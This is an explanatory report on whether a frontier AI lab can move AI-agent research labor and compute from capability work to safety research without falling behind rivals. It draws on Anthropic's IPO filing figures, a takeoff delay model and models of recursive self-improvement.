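# Whether a frontier AI lab can move automated research labor to safety without losing ground to rivals

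## What would a lab be diverting, and what does it mean to lose ground?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. People used to do all the research at these labs, but a growing share is now automated research labor, which is work done by AI agents. These agents are copies of the lab's own models that write code, run experiments and analyze the results with limited supervision. How much of this labor a lab has depends on how capable the agents are and how much computing power ("compute") the lab uses to run them.

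A lab can use automated research labor for capability research, which makes models stronger, or for safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous behavior. Diversion means moving agents or compute from capability research to safety research. A lab that diverts has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, so it may fall behind. How far behind it would fall depends on what it moves and on what counts as falling behind.

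### The inputs to AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides research work between the two main research jobs in a lab. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for the engineers' tasks, especially coding.

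Behind both jobs stand five inputs that a lab can move:

- **Human researchers.** Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and that count includes sales and operations staff. A lab can reassign people, but it cannot copy them.
- **AI agents.** A lab buys their labor with inference compute, meaning chips that run a finished model. Another agent costs only the chips it runs on, and a new instruction is enough to reassign it.
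- **Experiment compute.** These chips test research ideas. Somebody has to try a new training method on real models before anyone knows whether it works.
- **Large training runs.** These produce the models that the lab will use and sell, and they tie up large blocks of chips at once.
- **Serving compute.** This is inference again, but for customers.

Everything on the list except the people runs on chips, so compute is the natural unit for measuring a diversion. It still matters whether the lab diverts agents or experiment compute, because if agents propose ideas faster than the lab has compute to test them, it can move some agents to safety while barely slowing its other research. A later section covers this argument.

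### How labs divide their compute

Labs rarely publish a breakdown of their compute spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of the choice between safety, capability and customers, collects the outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimated that OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development. For 2025, the estimates are about half for OpenAI and about 60 percent for Anthropic. Because OpenAI's estimated share fell that much in one year, no such share should be treated as constant.

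Better evidence arrived on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Gan reads its accounts as putting at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 outside paying customers. A separate reading of the same accounts, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), gives the dollar amounts:

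| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | up to $0.12bn | up to $0.64bn | up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $1.20bn | at least $5.93bn | at least 66% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 100% |

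The 73 percent figure is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure research alone. It includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Without that use, the share is at least about 66 percent, which still combines capability research, safety research, large training runs and the staff's everyday use of Claude, including the sales team's.

Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. The estimate covers a single week of 2026 and relies on best-effort labels, so it is a rough guide at most. If research takes around two thirds of Anthropic's total compute, safety gets roughly 4 percent of the total. Gan's own model assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The customer share looks high compared with the 2026 accounts.

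A share of compute spending can differ a good deal from a share of chips, because Anthropic rents some compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this short-term compute came to $5.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the first amendment to the filing, dated 2 November. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over nine months, which implies roughly $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Short-term compute therefore made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

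The filing, as quoted by Gan, describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If that is literally true, there is no technical obstacle to moving a chip from serving a bank to running a safety experiment. But the filing also warns that if Anthropic's needs change, the company may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them, and the pool is a mix of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic also plans its compute as a total rather than by workload, which would make it easy for the company to order a diversion but hard for anyone to audit it.

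Buying extra chips for safety mostly doesn't avoid the tradeoff. Customer demand exceeds the compute Anthropic has, according to the filing, so any extra chip it manages to rent for safety could instead have gone to a paying customer or a stronger model.

### How much of the research AI already does

The most direct measure comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervise that work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so it was not independent. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days' length under human direction. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements.

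The amended filing adds figures that are harder to manipulate, because a company answers to securities regulators for them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. The daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Since April, the monthly value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

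The filing's comparison values the agents' work at customer prices, which are far above what the chips cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. The chips that run the agents therefore cost Anthropic much less than the value it reports, and the comparison does not show whether they cost more or less than the staff. But if a lab cannot serve every customer who wants to buy, the customer price is a fair guide to what it gives up by keeping the agents for itself. The filing's figure also covers all internal use, not just research.

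A lab can produce more code without making faster progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, separates software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) from research taste (deciding which experiments are worth running). It finds that AI is improving rapidly at software engineering, but the evidence on research taste is less clear. Its evidence conflicts on the question that matters most here, whether partial automation already speeds up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

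In the November amendment, Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, Rijo reports. The statement appears among the risk factors, where companies list things that might happen. It is a forecast that draws on internal estimates and expectations for future models, though Anthropic is best placed to make it.

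### Leads, takeoff and handoff

In this report, a lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the capability the leading lab has now. Spending the lead means accepting delay, up to the size of the lead, to get safety work done first. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead and accepts six months of delay. If its rival keeps the same pace, the lab will still be three months ahead at the end, but that lead may be smaller or gone if the rival speeds up or copies what the lab has published.

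The takeoff period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan uses a length of 18 months at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and cites forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months. During this period a lab may reach a handoff, the point at which it lets AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. Going by the filing, Anthropic has not reached this point, since its engineers still direct and review what Claude produces. Research on whether the AI can be trusted with that role has to come before the handoff, so a few months of delay at the right moment could help a safety team a great deal.

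### Three ways of losing ground

"Falling behind" can mean three different things, and a diversion can cause one without the others.

The first way a lab can lose ground is delay, measured in calendar months. It reaches a given capability later than it would have. Diverting compute to safety causes delay when that compute comes out of capability research. In Gan's model, taking the compute from customers causes no delay, because capability research keeps its full share.

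A lab can also lose ground in capability on a given date, which is how a customer or a general would compare two labs. The same one-month delay produces a larger capability gap as research speeds up. In Gan's scenario, a model at the end of the takeoff period does research ten times as fast as one at the start, for the same compute, and growth in compute multiplies the pace by a further 2.8, so capability advances about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. If capability is scored as 0 at the start of the takeoff period and 100 at the end, Gan's equations imply that a lab one month behind schedule trails by about 1 point after the first month, but by about 25 points at month 18. These numbers depend on assumptions about the speedup, and capability has no natural unit.

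Finally, a lab can lose ground in revenue and customers, and taking compute from customers does this immediately. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of serving compute brought in nearly seven dollars. At that average, moving one percent of its total compute from customers to safety would have cost about $610 million in revenue over the six months. The true loss would probably be smaller, since a sensible lab would drop its least valuable customers first.

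Weaker models can also reduce revenue, though the link is loose. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but growth slowed to about 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical use, and on customers' objections to how one model retained their data. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises another possibility, that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation, and one quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

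Losing money this way can later set a lab back by months. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by the end of September and shortly after, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI estimates that recouping such commitments requires hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. A lab that misses that target will have fewer chips for research of any kind.

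### The two opposed claims

One side holds that competition prevents labs from moving automated research labor to safety. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive labs to automate their research as fast as they can, even where the developers dislike the effects. Anthropic tells investors in a filing that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that using compute internally compounds the gains. On this view, a lab that moves an agent to safety loses the agent's output and everything that output would have sped up afterwards. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", with AI building better AI, and as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also finds that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unilaterally. Proponents of this view argue that a lab that diverts labor alone gives up its place to a less careful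 rival and loses any say over how the most powerful systems turn out.

The other side holds that a leader can spend its lead on safety. A lab that uses its lead only to extend it gets no safety from being ahead. In the AI Futures Project's example, a rival needs about a year to catch up, which would leave room for a delay of several months. Those who take this view expect the delay to be modest, because research slows by less than the cut in compute and because agents may be plentiful where experiment compute is scarce. Part of the compute could come from customers, which would reduce revenue but not capability. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, so the law does not require it to put profit first. According to its filing, the company already delays some releases so that safety measures can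 keep up. On this view, moving research labor to safety would extend a practice that has not yet made the company lose the race.

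## How many months does moving compute to safety cost?

If a lab moved a tenth of its research compute to safety, it would reach the end of the takeoff period about 18 days late, or about four months late if it moved half. Both figures come from the takeoff model that Gan uses in preprints from October and November 2026. Most of the model's inputs are assumptions, so the reasons the delays are so short matter more than the exact figures.

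### The model

The model follows one lab through the takeoff period. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months, whatever the lab does with it. Capability research gets a share x of the total, so it runs on xK of compute. The pace at which capability rises is then:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is the research productivity of the lab's current model, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period as better AI speeds up work on its successors. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of research when research compute changes by one percent. Gan sets it at 0.5, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Such diminishing returns are plausible, because a lab that has to run fewer experiments will drop the least promising first. But 0.5 is an assumption,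 and Gan cites no measurement of it from any lab.

Gan's full-speed lab keeps the baseline split of 50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety and 45 percent customers, and finishes in 18 months. Gan takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the group calls tentative. The group's published forecasts for this stretch have long tails, and Gan reports 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The split and the tenfold rise in productivity are also assumptions.

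The growth rate of compute has slightly more evidence behind it. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, doubling about every six months. Gan treats this as a fast case, since Anthropic was growing faster than most labs. Spending can also grow faster than the number of chips when a lab rents at high short-term prices.

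Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, which is a reason to want an independent check. Anyone can check the delay formula by hand.

### The delay formula

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the arrival date in three steps:

1. Divide the pace by φ(F). This leaves (xK)^ε, which Gan calls research capacity. Compute doubles every six months and the elasticity is 0.5, so at a fixed share research capacity doubles every 12 months. Its monthly growth rate is γ, about 0.058.
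2. Add up research capacity from the start until the finish in month T. If K starts at 1, the total is x^ε × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ.
3. The total that a lab needs to get from F = 0 to F = 1 depends only on φ, so it is the same at every research share. Write the total once for the slowed lab and once for the full-speed lab, set the two equal, and solve for the finish date.

The result is:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

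At full speed, the lab has a research share of x₀ = 50 percent and finishes in month T₀ = 18. A lab that holds its research share at x throughout finishes in month T. By month T, research capacity at a fixed share has grown by a factor of e^(γT), which is 2^1.5, or about 2.83, at month 18.

If a lab halves its research share to 25 percent, x₀/x is 2 and its square root is 1.41, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so the lab finishes 4.1 months late, which matches Gan's figure. The other rows below use the same formula and assume that the entire share taken from research goes to safety.

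| Research share | Safety share | Cut in research compute | Finish (month) | Delay (months) | Ceiling on delay at any elasticity (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | none | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 10% | 10% | 18.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 15% | 20% | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 25% | 40% | 21.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 30% | 50% | 22.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Safety starts with so little compute that moving five points to it doubles the amount, for a delay of 0.6 months. Anthropic spends roughly 4 percent of its total compute on safety, which is similar to Gan's baseline. If capability research takes 60 percent of Anthropic's compute (a guess, since the accounts don't list it separately), the company could double its safety compute for a delay of about 12 days over the whole takeoff period.

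These delays are measured against the lab's own full-speed schedule. If the lab halved its research, a rival four months behind that kept to the full-speed schedule would catch up just as the takeoff period ended. To finish 12 months late, the lab would have to cut research from 50 percent of its compute to 7.7 percent.

### Why the delay is smaller than the cut

The elasticity is part of the explanation. With ε at 0.5, halving research compute slows research by only 29 percent. If the lab's compute never grew, 18 months of research would take about 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. Compute growth reduces the delay to 4.1 months, because the slowed lab has more chips by the time it does its later research.

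Compute growth also caps the delay, whatever the elasticity. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that a lab that starts late can follow the full-speed path with a smaller share of its compute. After a 12-month wait, its compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of the total does the work that one half would have done at the start. After a six-month wait, one quarter is enough. A lab that did no research for six months and then ran it at 25 percent would finish exactly six months late. A lab that runs research at 25 percent from the first day must finish sooner, so halving the research share delays the lab by less than six months, whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 1.

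This ceiling is the most useful thing in the model for a lab weighing a diversion, because it holds even if Gan's guess about the elasticity is badly wrong. But it relies on compute growth, and the delay from halving research looks quite different when compute grows more slowly:

| Research elasticity | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
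| 0.3 | 2.9 months | 3.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.5 | 4.1 months | 5.4 months | 7.5 months |
| 1.0 | 5.4 months | 8.6 months | 18.0 months |

Every cell comes from Gan's formula, with the full-speed takeoff period held at 18 months. If compute doubles every six months, changing the elasticity changes the result by only two and a half months, but if compute stays constant, halving research causes a delay of anywhere from about three months to a year and a half, depending on the elasticity. The right-hand columns are therefore more relevant than the left for anyone who expects chip supply, power or money to run short during the takeoff period.

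The length of the takeoff period matters less. Each percentage point that a lab takes from research sets the lab back 0.11 months if the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Gan puts the figure at 0.07 months for a nine-month period and 0.15 months for a 36-month one.

A lab can also make the cut temporary. If it halves its research share for the first six months and then returns to full speed, by Gan's equations it is 1.6 months behind schedule when the cut ends. It is only 0.7 months behind at the finish, because the research it missed was a small part of the total. The same cut between months 12 and 18 leaves the lab 1.4 months behind at the finish, twice as much. But total compute has quadrupled by month 12, so the later cut gives the safety teams four times as many chips.

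Two simplifications probably make the estimated delays too long. The formula treats capability research as a single block of compute, so a lab that halves it gives up half its agents and half its experiment compute. If agents are in surplus, moving only agents would cause a shorter delay. The formula also assumes that safety work adds nothing to capability. Gan tests an alternative in which each unit of safety compute adds as much to capability as 0.2 units of capability research. Moving 25 points from research to safety then delays the lab by about 2.9 months instead of 4.1.

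The simplified treatment of recursive improvement could shift the estimated cost in the other direction. The function φ cancels out in the third step of the derivation, so better models speed up the slowed lab exactly as much as the full-speed lab at the same level of capability. The next section covers whether the cost compounds.

### Taking the compute from customers instead

The lab can also take the safety compute from what it uses to serve customers. This leaves every capability date unchanged, but customers get less service during the takeoff period.

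In Gan's main case, customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the takeoff period, and the lab loses no time. Taking the same amount of compute from research would have delayed the lab by about 1.2 months. Gan finds that the lab does best by taking customers' compute early, while the amount is still relatively small and the models are weaker. The most finely timed version starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, and safety's share returns to 5 percent once capability is halfway up the index, around month 15.

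Gan measures services with an index rather than in revenue, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that the lost revenue could be large. Paying customers account for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, so taking 9.8 percentage points from them would remove more than a third of the compute that serves them. At the company's average revenue per dollar of serving compute, it would lose about $6 billion in revenue over six months, though probably somewhat less in practice.

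Gan compares taking compute from research with taking it from customers by how much catastrophe risk each removes per unit of customer services lost. Taking it from research also reduces customer services, because slower research delays the end of the takeoff period, when the lab can hand its research compute over to customers. In the baseline, taking compute from research removes more risk per unit of services lost if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all compute at the end of takeoff. Above that share, taking it from customers removes more.

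That answer reverses within the range of plausible inputs. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, or if the elasticity is below 0.31, the lab loses less by taking compute from research, no matter how much customers could use. If research takes less than 42 percent, or if the elasticity is above 0.85, the lab loses less by taking compute from customers, even if they could use no more than they already get.

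Gan concludes from this test that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, which is above the 64 percent mark. But that figure includes free use of Claude and safety research. Without them the share is about 62 percent, and part of that is everyday use by staff, so the accounts don't show whether capability research's share is above or below 64 percent. Gan concedes that free users and internal use make the comparison less clear.

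A bigger problem with using this test to advise a lab that acts alone is that it leaves out the effect of revenue on compute. Gan wrote it for a regulator who wants to reduce catastrophe risk and counts lost services as the downside. A lab in a race cares about months because of its rivals, and about revenue because it pays for chips. In Gan's calculation, compute keeps doubling every six months however many customers the lab turns away. That is reasonable for a year or so, because Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments. Over a longer period, a lab that gives up enough revenue will have to buy fewer chips, and its capability dates will slip after all. In an extreme case, where the lost revenue stretched the doubling time of compute from six months to 12, Gan's equations imply that the lab would finish in month 22.5, slightly worse than if it had served its customers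 in full and halved its research share.

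## Does the cost compound when AI systems improve their successors?

When a lab moves agents from capability research to safety, its next model is a little weaker than it would have been. That model then does worse research on its successor, and the loss compounds with each generation. A lab that moved a fifth of its research compute to safety might therefore end up much more than a fifth behind.

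Whether the loss compounds depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab that cuts research from 50 to 40 percent of its compute finishes 1.3 months late, no matter how strongly better AI speeds up research. But on the day a rival that made no cut finishes, the lab's model is only about half as good at AI research as the rival's.

### The case for compounding

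AI agents produce better algorithms, which make the agents more capable and let the lab run more of them on the same chips. A lab that diverts agents to safety gives up some of this growth relative to a rival that diverts none. Research also speeds up during takeoff, so losing a month near the end means losing far more capability than losing a month today. If the lab later tries to catch up, its rival's agents will already be better researchers than its own.

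This argument depends on strong feedback from better AI to better research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and if the difficulty rises fast enough, progress fades even when AI does all the research.

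### The feedback model

Economists usually describe this contest between feedback and diminishing returns with an equation for the pace of innovation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to a lab that has fully automated AI research. They suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, have replaced every human researcher. The lab's compute stays constant from then on, so all further progress comes from software, which covers algorithms, data and training methods. The pace is:

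pace of software progress = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software the lab has already reached, and a is a constant. R is research effort, which combines AI labor and experiment compute: R = labor^α × compute^(1−α). Since AI does all the work, labor rises in proportion to S, and this closes the loop. The other symbols have these median values:

- **λ = 0.6.** Doubling research effort overnight less than doubles the pace, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.
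- **α = 0.5.** Labor and experiment compute matter equally.
- **β = 0.25.** Improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

A one percent rise in S adds λα = 0.3 percent to the growth rate of software through the extra labor, and subtracts β = 0.25 percent because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The ratio of the two is the returns parameter, r = λα/β, here 1.2. Without new chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

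At an r of 1.2, software progress accelerates only slowly, with each doubling taking about 3 percent less time than the one before. At 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling takes 14 percent less time, and at 0.4, the bottom of the range, it takes 37 percent more. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has a ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. A lab that starts at 1.2 would drop below 1 after one sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the ceiling.

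Davidson and Houlden reach the estimate of 1.2 by adjusting data on image-recognition software, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double that to 2.8 because efficient training also produces smarter models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Several of these steps are guesses, and changing one or two could push the result below 1.

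Their own estimate is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. They also see about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years.

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also from Forethought, had reached a similar view. It found that software had been improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which in their model makes the feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. According to an automated summary, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research output, extra AI labor affects only the remaining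 third, and the returns fall by a factor of three, to below 1, which is too low for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns. The two sides mostly disagree about how much experiments limit research, which the next section discusses.

### How strong the loop is today

Davidson and Houlden's r applies to a lab with no human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated labs have already reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even without more staff or chips.

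In their test, AI self-improvement sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index. Nobody has measured this properly, but it would have to be at least 15 percent for the product to exceed 1.

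Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't established that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high and conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

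That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. One estimate in their data tables has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent gain, and the loop passes. But the fourfold gain is at the top of the range. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 percent a point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the extra effort hasn't produced matching progress, the threshold should be higher than 15 percent.

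The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The loop is probably real but not yet self-sustaining. Epoch AI's finding of no recent speedup as of August 2026 fits that reading better than Anthropic's warning to investors that dramatic acceleration may be imminent, though the warning is about the future.

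Even a loop that passes the test may not keep running. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50 percent efficient, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Progress is then limited by the parts that AI doesn't help with. A stall helps a lab that has diverted labor to safety, because a rival that has hit a bottleneck is much easier to catch.

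### Months behind and capability behind

The strength of the loop matters less for the delay than the compounding argument suggests. In Gan's model, the help a lab gets from its AI depends only on how capable that AI is. When a slowed lab reaches 0.71 on the capability index, it gets exactly as much help from its AI as a full-speed rival got at that level. The slowed lab only has less research compute, so it takes somewhat longer over each stretch, and the feedback drops out of the delay formula.

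On any given date, the slowed lab has a weaker model than its rival because it is late. Treating the delay and the weaker model as separate losses counts the same loss twice.

The table compares a lab that keeps 40 percent of its compute on research with a rival that starts from the same position but keeps 50 percent on research. All the figures follow from Gan's equations.

| Month | Rival's capability | Slowed lab's capability | Months behind | Slowed lab's research productivity, relative to rival |
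|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.2 | 51% |

The slowed lab finishes at month 19.3. Its delay does not compound, because compute keeps growing. The lab loses half a month in the first six months and only about a third of a month in the last six. The capability gap, however, widens faster over time, from 1 point to 4 and then to 29 on a 100-point scale.

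A stronger loop makes the contrast sharper. Here the full-speed takeoff period stays at 18 months while the effect of better AI on research changes:

| Rise in research productivity over the takeoff period | Delay at the finish (months) | Slowed lab's capability when rival finishes | Slowed lab's research productivity at that point, relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.89 | 100% |
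| 10-fold (Gan's assumption) | 1.3 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 100-fold | 1.3 | 0.47 | 9% |

Stronger feedback would probably also shorten the takeoff period. With a full-speed length of nine months, the same diversion costs 0.8 months.

Davidson and Houlden's model has the same property as Gan's. A lab that runs 20 percent fewer agents and experiments progresses more slowly by the same factor at every level of software, so it needs 14 percent more time to reach any given level, whether r is 0.4 or 3.6. That adds 2.6 months to an 18-month stretch, about twice Gan's figure, mostly because Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant.

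A gap of 29 points on Gan's index may be hard to interpret, but Davidson and Houlden's scenarios offer a rough way to express it as months of progress at AI's recent pace. If AI is advancing at three times that pace, a lab that is 1.3 months late trails by about four months of such progress. At ten times that pace, it trails by a little over a year.

For a lab that starts level with its rival, that is a serious gap. For a lab with a lead, the delay in months is a better measure, because a leader whose delay is shorter than its lead stays ahead throughout. Suppose the rival follows the full-speed schedule two months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is at 0.60 on the index if the leader diverted no labor, and at 0.80 if the leader cut research to 40 percent. Diverting labor therefore halves the leader's advantage at the finish, from 40 points to 20, but the leader never falls behind.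 Because the index climbs steeply near the end, a small lead in time produces a large gap in points, just as a short delay does.

### A temporary diversion

In Gan's model, the delay caused by briefly diverting labor shrinks after the diversion ends, whereas a loss that compounded like lost savings would keep growing. A lab that cuts research from 50 to 40 percent for the first six months, then returns to full speed, is about 16 days behind when the cut ends and 8 days behind at the finish. With no growth in compute, the delay would stay at about 19 days.

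The capability gap still widens, from 1 point at month 6 to 8 points at month 18, even though the lab has been back at full speed for a year and is closer to its rival in time. Both labs are following the same curve a few days apart, and the curve is steepening fast enough that a shorter delay produces a larger gap in points. Someone who watched only benchmark scores would see the lab falling further behind and might well wrongly conclude that the early diversion had caused a compounding loss.

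The same six-month cut at the end of the takeoff period, from month 12 to month 18, leaves the lab at 0.84 when its rival finishes, and the lab finishes about 16 days late. A permanent cut leaves it at 0.71, and it finishes 39 days late. A lab can therefore avoid most of the capability gap by diverting resources for a limited time, especially early on, though at that stage it has fewer chips and weaker agents to give its safety teams.

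### When the delay does feed on itself

The feedback cancels under the assumptions that research productivity depends only on the lab's own capability and that compute grows on a fixed schedule. Real labs violate these assumptions in several ways.

AI models arrive in generations. Gan's hypothetical lab benefits from each improvement at once, but a real lab has to train a new model first, which can take months. This training time slows both faster and slower labs, but it slows a faster lab slightly more, because its research has moved further ahead of its last finished model. On average, fixed training times should therefore make the delay a little shorter.

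Training runs also make the delay uneven. Suppose a lab starts a big training run every four months, and moving research labor to safety puts it 1.3 months behind. About two times in three, its new methods will still be ready for the next run. Otherwise they will miss it and go into the one four months later. Forethought lists long training runs among the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but expects better algorithms to shorten them. When Davidson and Houlden add retraining to their model, its probabilities change by no more than two percentage points.

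Revenue is a bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models earn a lab more money, which it spends on chips to produce still better models. How much this loop matters depends on what customers pay for.

If a lab's revenue depends only on how good its own models are, the delay still doesn't grow without limit. But the lab no longer gets new chips simply because time has passed, which had helped limit the delay. Cutting research from 50 to 40 percent then delays the lab by 2.1 months instead of 1.3.

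If customers instead buy from whichever lab is ahead at the time, a lab that falls behind loses customers, buys fewer chips and falls further behind. The compounding argument is right in this case. Even if losing customers only stretched the doubling time of the lab's compute from six months to seven, the cut to 40 percent would delay the lab by 2.4 months, nearly twice as long as before.

The loop through revenue should be slower than the loop through research, because labs contract for compute years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues also note that labs have financed most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. Patient investors might keep funding a lab through a weak quarter, but investors who expect the winner to take everything could stop funding a lab as soon as its models fall behind, long before its revenue does. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter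 of 2026 is a reason to take the risk seriously, though weaker models are only one possible explanation.

The revenue loop may be weaker if AI progress first accelerates on narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimizing training code, and is slower on the broader work that most businesses pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think this may happen. A lab that moved research labor to safety during such a period would fall behind in research ability sooner than in the products it sells.

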